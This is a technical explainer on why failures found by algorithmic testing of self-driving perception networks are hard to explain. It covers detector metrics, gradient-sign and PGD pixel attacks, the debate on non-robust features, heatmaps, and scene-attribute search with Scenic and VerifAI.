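# Why failures found by algorithmic testing of driving perception are hard to explain

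## What an algorithmic test finds and what an explanation must add

A self-driving car's perception software determines where other vehicles are, whether a person is stepping off the kerb and whether the light is red, and the car acts on its output. Neural networks handle most of these tasks. They learn from labelled examples and contain no written rule for what a pedestrian or a red light looks like, so nobody can check them by reading them. Engineers therefore test them on inputs whose right answer they know. In algorithmic test generation, a search or optimisation procedure rather than a person picks those inputs, and it can find thousands of failures.

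An algorithmic test gives the engineer a set of images on which the network failed. To repair the network, or to keep the car out of situations the network cannot handle, the engineer has to work out what the images have in common. A useful explanation identifies a failure pattern, which is a condition, described in terms a person understands, under which the network fails much more often than usual. For example, the network might miss red lights when the sun is low behind them.

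### From sensor to steering

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the common architecture as a chain of four modules: sensing, perception, planning and control. The sensing module collects camera images, radar returns, satellite positions and three-dimensional point clouds from LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Shadow and bright sunlight interfere with cameras more than they do with LiDAR. Fog and snow interfere with both, and in one set of trials in the survey they cut LiDAR's range by 20 to 40 metres.

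Perception uses this data for localisation, detection and tracking. Localisation matches LiDAR points against a detailed map to work out where the car is on the road. Detection finds lanes and traffic lights, mostly from camera images, and other road users, often from camera, radar and LiDAR data combined. Tracking links detections of the same object, such as a cyclist, across successive frames. The planning module predicts where those objects will go and computes a trajectory for the car, and the control module turns it into steering and braking commands.

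Some systems replace most of this chain with a single "end-to-end" network that maps sensor data directly to driving commands. These systems are still the minority. Of the 100 practitioners and researchers surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 80% worked on modular systems and 20% on end-to-end ones.

In a modular car, an engineer can test one module or the whole system. The simplest test runs the detector on a recorded image and compares its boxes with the labels. A closed-loop test runs the whole system, usually in a simulator, where every steering command changes the next camera image. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in a single such scenario, with its outputs feeding back into later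 inputs, and that this makes the root cause of a failure much harder to find. A test on single images avoids this difficulty but doesn't show whether the error would have changed how the car drives.

### Scoring a detector

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Bosch researchers on testing traffic-light detectors, uses a common type of detector to explain the scoring. The network divides the image into grids at several scales and, for each cell, proposes a few boxes and a score for each class (red, green, yellow, off or background). A clean-up step then removes overlapping boxes.

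To decide whether a proposed box $B$ is right, the tester compares it with the box $G$ that a person drew around the real light, and computes the overlap, or intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(B \cap G)}{\text{area}(B \cup G)}$$

A box that reaches the usual threshold of 0.5 is a correct detection, and a box below it is a false detection. A real light that no box matches is a missed detection. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. In an example from Gou and colleagues, there are three real lights and four proposed boxes, two of them correct, so precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3.

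Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold a box must meet to count. Lowering the threshold lets more boxes count, so the detector finds more of the real objects but usually raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision (AP), a number from 0 to 1.

AP is useful for ranking detectors but poor for diagnosing their failures. Two detectors with the same AP may fail differently. One may fail on distant lights, while the other may mistake brake lights for red signals. Gou and colleagues say that one aggregate number is far from enough to understand or improve a detector.

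### Test generation as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $F$ for the model. In the standard form that Tang and colleagues give, the algorithm looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the image that produces a wrong output. A closely related form fixes a budget $\varepsilon$ for the size of the change and looks for the worst error within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

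Here $L$ is a number that grows as the output gets worse. For a detector, the tester has to choose what "worse" means. Some attacks in the survey hide an object from the detector and others make it report objects that are not there, so they need different choices of $L$.

The search need not work on pixels. Let $z$ stand for whatever quantities the algorithm may change, and $g$ for the program that turns them into an input, and the same problem reads

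$$\max_{z \in Z}\; L\big(F(g(z)),\, y(z)\big)$$

where $Z$ is the search space, including any budget. Three kinds of search space matter for driving perception. In a pixel search, $z$ is the change to each pixel and $g$ simply adds it to the photograph. In a search over scene attributes, $z$ is a list such as time of day, distance and vehicle type, and $g$ is a simulator that renders the scene. In a latent-space search, $z$ is the short list of numbers by which a trained generative model encodes an image, and $g$ is the part of that model that decodes the numbers back into a picture. The choice settles in advance what sort of answer can come out. A scene attribute has a name before the search begins. A latent number has none until someone finds out what it controls, and Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey by authors from much of the German car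 industry and several research institutes, warn that such codes become interpretable only if they line up with concepts people already have.

How the algorithm searches for a failure depends on its access to the model. A white-box search uses the network's internal parameters to compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises $L$ fastest, and repeatedly steps in that direction. A black-box search can only submit inputs and read outputs. It estimates the gradient from many queries, generates new candidates from the best so far, or attacks a substitute network that imitates the real one. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 60% of those who test single modules and about 90% of those who test whole systems use black-box testing. White-box access gives the engineer every parameter, but a gradient alone doesn't explain a failure. It only gives a direction at one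 particular image, and doesn't show which other images would fail or what they would look like to a person.

The formula has no term for realism, as Tang and colleagues note of the pixel version, and it assumes that the label $y$ still holds after the change. An algorithm can therefore satisfy the objective by blackening a traffic light until no human could make it out, without finding a real failure. The formula also has no term that links one failure to another. Each run solves the problem only for its own starting image, so many runs produce many separate solutions.

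### The 2020 problem and the gap now

Gou and colleagues complain in their introduction that most attack methods add noise that is too faint to notice and has no physical meaning a person could use. They also say that, with the methods of the day, nobody knew what patterns the adversarial examples shared, why they existed or how to improve on them. Their own system searches a learned latent space for changes they hoped would be more meaningful. More worryingly, they left open whether the patterns, once found, would be explainable or useful in practice. A year later, Houben and colleagues wrote that an analytical interpretation of adversarial examples was still missing.

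More recent surveys describe a gap that remains but has changed. In about 59% of the follow-up answers that Liao and colleagues collected, respondents asked for more diverse corner cases (rare and extreme situations), so a good part of the field still wants more failures. In about 30%, they asked for better testing criteria, above all for whole-system and end-to-end tests, where the outcome is easy to get but the cause is hard to find. One respondent wrote that "it is hard to find what part went wrong". Here the question is which module failed. The Bosch question was what the failing inputs have in common, and it arises even when the failed module is known.

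People who test perception modules were the most satisfied group in the same survey, with 79% rating their current methods positively. This is weak evidence that the 2020 problem has gone away. The rating was about whether testing meets requirements such as safety, robustness and real-time response, and a method can meet those without explaining the failures it finds. Some respondents also came from the authors' own network, and most respondents worked at research institutes.

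Shaw and colleagues found many reviews of how to test driving systems and none of how to debug them. They divide debugging into three tasks: locating the fault, explaining how the input leads to the failure, and repairing it. In ordinary software the search for a fault can end at a line of code, but a trained detector has no such line, so its failures need to be described in terms of inputs. Neural-network tools in general seem not to provide such a description. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports, from four interviews that were not specific to driving, that tools help people build and train models but often do little to show why a model fails. One interviewee had written scripts that log the details of every failure in a table, as a first step toward finding patterns.

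### Four tests of a failure pattern

It is easy to come up with an explanation after looking through a folder of failures, so a claimed pattern should pass four tests before anyone relies on it.

A person must be able to state an explanation in words. Labels such as "cluster 7" or "high values of the twelfth latent number" don't explain a failure until somebody establishes what those inputs have in common. Sometimes the correct explanation is awkward to put into words. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes crashes of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in terms of time to collision, distance and relative speed. Failures rarely came from one extreme value. In one scenario they occurred at distances above 150 metres and with very long times to collision, provided the relative speed was modest. Those failures were in planning and control,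 but nothing suggests that perception failures are easier to describe.

The pattern must also predict failures on inputs that were not used to find it. To check whether a condition explains the failures, the tester has to compare the failure rate when the condition holds with the rate when it does not, which requires keeping the passes as well as the failures. Suppose a search tries 1,000 images and the detector fails on 100 of them, 90 of which show night scenes. If 900 of the 1,000 images show night scenes, the failure rate is 10% both by night and by day, so darkness does not explain the failures. Search algorithms make it easy to mistake such a condition for a cause because they concentrate on regions where they have already found failures.

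A condition that predicts failures may not cause them. Night images may also contain more rain, headlight glare and motion blur, and any of these could be the cause. An explanation must therefore also show that changing the condition changes the outcome. To check this, the tester takes a scene on which the detector fails, removes the suspected condition, holds everything else fixed and runs the detector again, then adds the condition to a scene on which the detector succeeded. Programmers use a similar technique called delta debugging, which Shaw and colleagues describe as repeating a failed test with parts of the input removed until only the parts needed to reproduce the failure remain. Removing the night from a photograph without altering anything else is harder than removing a line from a text file.

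Finally, the condition must occur on real roads. Houben and colleagues observe that images made to provoke wrong predictions may not represent anything a deployed system would encounter. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, about half of the follow-up answers included the concern that simulators miss real conditions such as changes in light and sensor noise.

An explanation can pass some of these tests and fail others. Researchers can compute a "universal" perturbation, a single layer of noise that fools a network on a whole set of images. It predicts failures, and adding or removing it changes whether the network fails. Yet nobody can say in ordinary words what it depicts, and no weather produces it.

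### What a pattern is for

The most direct use of a failure pattern is in choosing training data. If the detector misses lights in low sun, the engineer can collect or generate more examples of them. The engineer can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes this approach, using an interpretable monitor to identify the operating conditions in which a perception component performs reliably. A pattern can help narrow the ODD only if the car can recognise the condition without relying on the detection that fails. The car could recognise heavy rain after dark this way, but not small red lights in front of dark trees, because it would have to detect the very lights it misses.

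A failure pattern can also supply a triggering condition for a safety case. ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is still not good enough for the situation. It defines a triggering condition as a particular circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction in the system, where that reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour or leaves the system unable to guard against foreseeable misuse. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness, perhaps a misclassification, is in the braking system, while the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification. The example does not say what that circumstance is, and a failure pattern should identify it.

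For a missed detection, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes in the triggering condition both the missed object and whatever else contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. "Fog" alone is therefore an incomplete description. The standard calls a candidate whose effect has not yet been established a "potential triggering condition", and most patterns found by a search should be classed this way at first. Confirming one as a triggering condition requires evidence that it leads to the error and that the error contributes to dangerous driving. The size of the risk then depends partly on how often the condition occurs. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) ties exposure to the occurrences of the triggering conditions, which in its example are ice plates lying on a truck ahead or falling from it.

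ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves them to a separate standard. A sticker that an attacker designs to fool a sign classifier is therefore a security matter, while dirt that happens to be in the wrong place on a sign could be a triggering condition, even though the same search algorithm can produce both images.

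## Why failures found by changing pixels have no pattern a person can name

The simplest way to search for failures is to slightly change the pixels of a photograph that the network handles correctly. This requires no simulator or list of scene attributes, but the failures it finds are the hardest for people to describe, partly because of how the search works.

### The gradient-sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a white-box search that takes a single step. The change $\eta$ that it adds to an image $x$ is

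$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $J$ is the cost that training tries to make small. The tester runs the image through the network and computes the cost. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters, then gives the gradient of the cost with respect to every number in the image. A colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The tester ignores how large each gradient is and keeps only its sign, which is plus if raising that number would raise the cost and minus if lowering it would. Every number in the image then moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to its sign.

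Later attacks repeat the step many times, bringing the image back within the permitted budget after each one. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

A single step can cause many errors. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an $\varepsilon$ that matched the smallest brightness change an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, they used a much larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which still leaves the digits easy for people to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

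### Many tiny shifts that add up

One explanation starts with a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the model has $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each input stays tiny however large the image is.

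Take a camera image of 1920 by 1200 pixels, which has 6,912,000 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.0001, with some weights positive and some negative, and each input moves by 1/255. A single input shifts the score by about 0.0000004. If all of them move in the harmful direction, the shifts add up:

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.0001 \times 6{,}912{,}000 \approx 2.7$$

If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of $n$:

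$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.0001 \times \sqrt{6{,}912{,}000} \approx 0.001$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that a light is present, a drop of 2.7 takes a detection from 90% confidence to 37%. Random noise would have to be about 2,600 times stronger than the pixel changes to typically lower the score that much, and noise that strong would be ten times the whole range from black to white.

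No single part of the image caused the failure. Restoring any square of 100 by 100 pixels to its original values recovers about 0.012 of the 2.7 drop in score. If the detector fails once the score has dropped by 1, changing any 2.55 million of the inputs is enough to cause the failure, and no particular input is necessary. Delta debugging, which reduces a failing test to the parts needed to make it fail, would therefore stop at an arbitrary subset of pixels, and a second run that removed pixels in a different order would stop at a different subset.

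Goodfellow and colleagues also tested an exactly linear model, a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of clean digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones. The harmful change is given by the sign of each weight, so it is the same pattern for every image, reversed between the two classes, and anyone can print it and look at it. Yet they report that people do not readily recognise the pattern as having anything to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7, so even complete access to a very simple model does not give an explanation of the failure that can be put into words.

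Deep networks are not linear, and whether the argument carries over to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and if the linear argument held, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. The paper found that they did not, and that the networks were markedly less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. Some successful attacks also violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers are no more robust. The linear argument therefore does not fully explain how deep networks behave. Its arithmetic still helps explain why a coordinated change can have so much more effect than a random one, because it requires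 only that most of the small shifts keep pushing in the same direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that random noise caused much smaller errors in a driving system than two attack algorithms did. They tested the network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. They altered only the part of each video frame that showed this vehicle. At distances under 20 metres, random noise produced an average error of 0.30 metres, the gradient-sign method 18.34 metres, and Auto-PGD, which alters the pixels in repeated steps, 34.45 metres.

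In their second task, by contrast, random noise hurt YOLOv8, a widely used detector, about as much as the gradient-sign method did. Its AP on stop signs was 0.70 under noise and 0.73 under the gradient-sign method. Strong enough noise can break any detector, so the comparison bears on the linear argument only if both changes are the same size. Still, an engineer can't assume that a detector that fails under a gradient attack would have withstood ordinary noise.

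### Patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not what the network's weights respond to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the weights respond to real patterns in photographs, including some that predict the correct label but that people can't see. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network can come to rely on these invisible patterns as readily as on ears or a tail. On this account, an attack changes the invisible patterns and leaves the visible ones alone.

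They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. One example is a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

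A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary photographs, and an attacker can reverse it.

Their main experiment tests whether such features exist by training a network on them alone. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then took each training image, chose a wrong class for it and altered the pixels until the classifier chose that class. They kept the typical change to about two brightness levels out of 255, so the image looked the same as before. They relabelled each image with the wrong class, trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

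If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. In one version of the experiment, it should have done even worse than guessing, because every image was labeled with the class after its true one on the list. Every cat was labeled "deer", so a network that learned from what people can see would call every test cat a deer. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure on a version of ImageNet restricted to nine broad classes of animal. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered test photographs.

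| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The alterations were the only source from which the new networks could have learned to recognise real cats, so they must contain information that distinguishes one class from another.

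This also explains why an image built to fool one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from them were also the ones the original attacks fooled most often.

A set of failing images may well have something in common, but the common feature may be like a universal perturbation, which predicts and causes failures without depicting anything a person can name.

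### Some of the failures belong to one copy of the network

The journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019, and two of them affect how far the experiment can be trusted. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of ordinary visible features, so he trained a simple linear model on robust features alone. With random new labels, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, so part of the 63.3% in the table probably has nothing to do with invisible patterns. With next-class labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% in the table for those labels is the figure to rely on.

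In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that contain no useful pattern. He changed each image so that one network misclassified it while a group of ten similar networks still classified it correctly. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained copy only 0.8% of the time, while standard PGD attacks fooled the new copy 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his attacks, the new network classified 2.5% of real photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD.

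He also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. He trained one on all-black and all-white images with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. The network memorised the wrong labels, which made it so fragile that a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its classification of almost every test image. A good classifier for the task could withstand changes of up to 0.9.

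Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that such bugs exist. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial inputs come from useful features. They argued that removing the bugs would not remove the problem.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind is. They repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10). They then trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random start, and compared the copies' outputs on the original and altered images. If the copies hardly reacted to an alteration, it counted as a bug, meaning that it exploits a quirk of one training run. With the loosest of their three thresholds, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks when each input could move by up to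 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

The size of the permitted change therefore determines what sort of failure a tester finds. If these results carry over to detectors, retraining the same detector from a new random start would remove most of the failures caused by the very smallest changes, but the new copy would have failures of its own. Looking for a road condition that explains such failures would be a waste of time. Failures from larger changes are more likely to share something that other networks also respond to.

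Crawford and colleagues describe a second, easier way to tell bugs from features, which is to apply the small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in the network's training. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of images built to be bugs went back to the correct one. Chen and colleagues defended openpilot in a similar way, with random resizing, padding or added noise. At close range this cut the Auto-PGD error from 34.45 metres to 5.04. The same treatment left an error of 4.51 metres on images with only random noise, so it seems to have removed nearly all of the attack's effect. That would fit a bug better than a feature, though only loosely, because Crawford and colleagues used transformations that were already part of the network's training.

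### Can anyone say what the invisible patterns are?

Researchers have tried to describe these non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Nakkiran suggests that an attack that makes a network mistake a dog for a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a demonstration that networks can learn from only the high-frequency part of an image, its finest detail.

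These descriptions make the patterns less mysterious, but they would not help much with a detector. A person can understand "slightly bluer", but the change is too small to see and is mixed with thousands of others. "Fine detail" is in every photograph, so an engineer can't collect more training images of it or program the car to slow down when it appears.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns should be called features. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using four methods. One method learned from labels, and the other three learned from the images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They scored each result against the same method trained on normal images and kept the worst of the four scores. On CIFAR-10, non-robust features scored 0.307 and robust features scored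 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

I find this argument persuasive about the patterns' general value, but it matters less for driving. Most detectors learn from labelled boxes, so they can use a shortcut that is specific to learning from labels.

### What a heatmap adds

To find out why a detector missed a light, engineers often start with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image the output is most sensitive to. The simplest kind shows the gradient of a score with respect to each pixel, with large values appearing bright. The attack uses the same sort of gradient, but the heatmap shows its size and usually not its sign.

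Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works at a coarser level. Inside the network, the image becomes a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which responds to some learned pattern at each location. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score $s$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad M = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

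It then stretches the map $M$ to the size of the photograph.

Both kinds of heatmap show where the network is sensitive, but not which property of the scene mattered. If a traffic light is covered by a bright patch, the network could be relying on the red lamp, the dark housing, the size of the light or its contrast with the sky. To find out, the engineer has to change each of these in turn and run the detector again. When the detector misses a light, it draws no box there, so the engineer must first choose which of its many rejected candidates to explain, and different choices can give different heatmaps.

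For failures made by changing pixels, even the location may be uninformative. In the worked example every weight has the same size, so the gradient map is a uniform grey, which is accurate but useless. Grad-CAM can't separate the pixels either. If the network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, one cell of the map covers 32 by 32 pixels. That is the size of a whole CIFAR-10 photograph, so any of the invisible patterns in the relabelling experiment would fit inside one cell.

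A simple way to check any heatmap method is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned and may just be tracing the edges in the photograph. If the map does change, it depends on the training in some way, but the engineer still doesn't know which property the network used.

Ilyas and colleagues point out that forcing an explanation to look sensible to people hides patterns the network uses. They argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to a person.

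Sensitivity maps are more obviously useful to an attacker, who needs to know only where to change the image. One attack that Chen and colleagues tested, CAP-Attack, uses such a map to find the most sensitive regions and then alters pixels within the box around the vehicle ahead. It produced an average error of 29.62 metres at close range.

### Measuring security without an explanation

Pixel attacks are still useful for testing whether an attacker could fool the detector, because that doesn't require knowing what the failures have in common. The relevant measure is how often the network still gets the right answer under the worst change anyone can find within a stated limit. Random testing can miss the problem entirely. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with random noise of the same size as the attack, and the gradient-sign method still fooled it 86.2% of the time. Training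 on the attacks themselves reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, an improvement they could measure without describing any of the failures.

A model's score under attack depends on how well the attack searches for failures, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. Auto-PGD is generally the stronger method and caused the largest errors in openpilot's distance estimates, but it left YOLOv8 with an AP of 0.95 on stop signs. A tester who ran only Auto-PGD would have called that detector secure, although the cruder gradient-sign method lowered its AP to 0.73.

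The size of the changes an attack is allowed to make matters just as much. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training images so that they contained mainly robust features. A network trained normally on these images kept 48.2% accuracy under a small attack, compared with 4.5% for a standard network. Crawford and colleagues built a similar set but allowed changes of up to 8/255 to each input value, making the attack several times larger overall. Their network kept 2.0% accuracy, while one trained directly against attacks kept 61.6%.

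### Gradients that look like something

Training a network against attacks may also make its failures easier to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. Other researchers later found that the gradients of robust networks tend to look more like meaningful parts of the image.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with a model of two classes whose inputs follow bell curves with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the inputs vary. The best ordinary classifier weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. It therefore relies heavily on any input that varies very little, even if the two classes barely differ there. Training against attacks replaces $\Sigma$ with

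$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger.

For example, suppose the first input has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.001. Nearly all of the difference that a person would see is in the first input, but the ordinary classifier gives the two inputs weights of 1 and 100. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.90. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the two class averages falls from 84 degrees to 41, so the gradient looks more like the visible difference between the classes. The classifier still gives the nearly invisible input slightly more weight than the visible one.

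The improvement comes with somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the robust network that Ilyas and colleagues trained classified 90.8% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for the standard network.

It is unclear how much of this applies to detectors. The proof covers a linear classifier with two classes, and the observation about weights comes from handwritten digits. A detector scores many candidate boxes and also predicts their positions, so there is no single line between two class averages for its gradient to align with. The gradient of a class score might come to resemble a traffic light while the gradient of a box's position still looked like noise.

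Even a gradient that clearly resembled a traffic light would describe only one photograph. It might show that a redder lamp in that spot would raise the score, which an engineer could have guessed. To learn that the detector misses lights when the sun is low, the engineer would have to compare scenes with the sun at different heights, which a pixel search does not produce.

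## Searching over listed scene attributes and extracting rules from the failures

To compare scenes with the sun at different heights, an engineer needs a simulator and a list of what may change: the hour, the weather, and the position, model and colour of every car. A search over this list records the named values for every image, whether the detector passed or failed on it. The engineer still has to work out which values matter, and can only find causes that are on the list.

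### Describing scenes with a program

An algorithm that places a dozen cars at random mostly produces nonsense, with cars that face backwards or overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language that avoids this. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, where a scene is a complete arrangement of objects and settings such as the time of day. Each run draws one scene, and a simulator turns it into an image. The simulator has the position of every car, so it also supplies the correct bounding boxes.

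Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, used Scenic to create images in Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), a video game with detailed streets. Here is a slightly condensed version of their first program, in which a car sits illegally on a striped traffic island:

```
param time = (6*60, 18*60)
ego = Car at -209.1 @ -686.2
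spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
intruder = Car at spot, facing (-90, 90) deg relative to ego.heading
require intruder in ego.visibleRegion
require ((angle to intruder) - ego.heading) < 0
require (distance from ego.position to intruder) >= 5
require (distance from ego.position to intruder) <= 20
```

Line 1 picks a time of day uniformly at random between 6:00 and 18:00, expressed in minutes after midnight. Line 2 puts the "ego" car, which carries the camera, at a fixed point on the game's map. Line 3 picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible to the camera, and line 4 puts another car there, turned up to 90 degrees either way from the ego car's heading. The four requirements keep only scenes in which the other car is fully in view, to the right (Scenic counts angles anticlockwise, so right is negative) and between 5 and 20 metres away.

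The program doesn't specify weather, car model or colour, so Scenic draws them at random from their full ranges: 14 kinds of weather, 14 models and any mix of red, green and blue. It draws whole scenes and discards those that break a requirement. For every reasonable program that Fremont and colleagues tried, Scenic found a valid scene within several hundred draws and a few seconds.

An engineer can test a detector with the language alone. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet, a detector designed for self-driving cars, on 4,000 general road scenes, then compared its results at noon in sunshine and at midnight in rain. Precision fell from 85.7% to 72.8%, while recall fell only from 94.3% to 92.8%. In the bad conditions, the detector drew many more wrong boxes but missed few extra cars. Because the time of day and the weather changed together, the comparison can't determine how much of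 the drop came from darkness and how much from rain.

### Letting an algorithm choose the values

Writing one program per condition only tests conditions that the engineer has thought of. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that searches over scene attributes for failures. A sampler picks the attribute values, a simulator runs the scene, and a monitor scores how close the car came to breaking a stated requirement, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle. Passive samplers ignore these scores and draw values at random or spread them evenly. Active samplers use earlier scores to pick values that look more likely to cause a failure.

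In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind a row of traffic cones. A network based on SqueezeDet estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes once they were less than 15 metres away. The search could change the positions and angles of all objects, the broken-down car's colour, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the broken-down car was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided.

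Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network can't detect cones in front of an orange car. This is plausible, but the paper gives no failure rates for cars of other colours for comparison.

VerifAI collects failing scenes in an "error table" with one row per failure and one column per attribute. For numerical attributes, it applies principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attributes along which the failures vary most. For attributes such as car model, it lists the most frequent values. Both summaries use only failures, so if an active sampler keeps drawing orange cars, most rows will list orange whether or not the color contributes to the failures. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that also keeps a table of safe scenes, so the engineer can compare the two.

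Viswanadha and colleagues also added a sampler that is less prone to dwell on early failures. It divides the range of each attribute into buckets and draws from the bucket $j$ with the highest value of

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2}{T_j}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of scenes from that bucket that failed, $T_j$ is the number of times the sampler has tried it, and $1/\delta$ is the number of draws so far. After 100 draws, a bucket with 20 failures in 40 tries has a $Q$ of about 0.98, while one with no failures in 4 tries has a $Q$ of about 1.52. The sampler therefore goes back to the neglected bucket. In seven traffic scenarios, it found slightly fewer failures than the older active sampler but spread them more widely. A failure here meant that two vehicles came within 5 metres of each other, so these experiments tested driving and not detection.

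The sampler keeps separate counts for each attribute, so they can show that close cars cause failures, but not that close cars of a particular model do. Finding such combinations takes a further step.

### Turning passes and failures into rules

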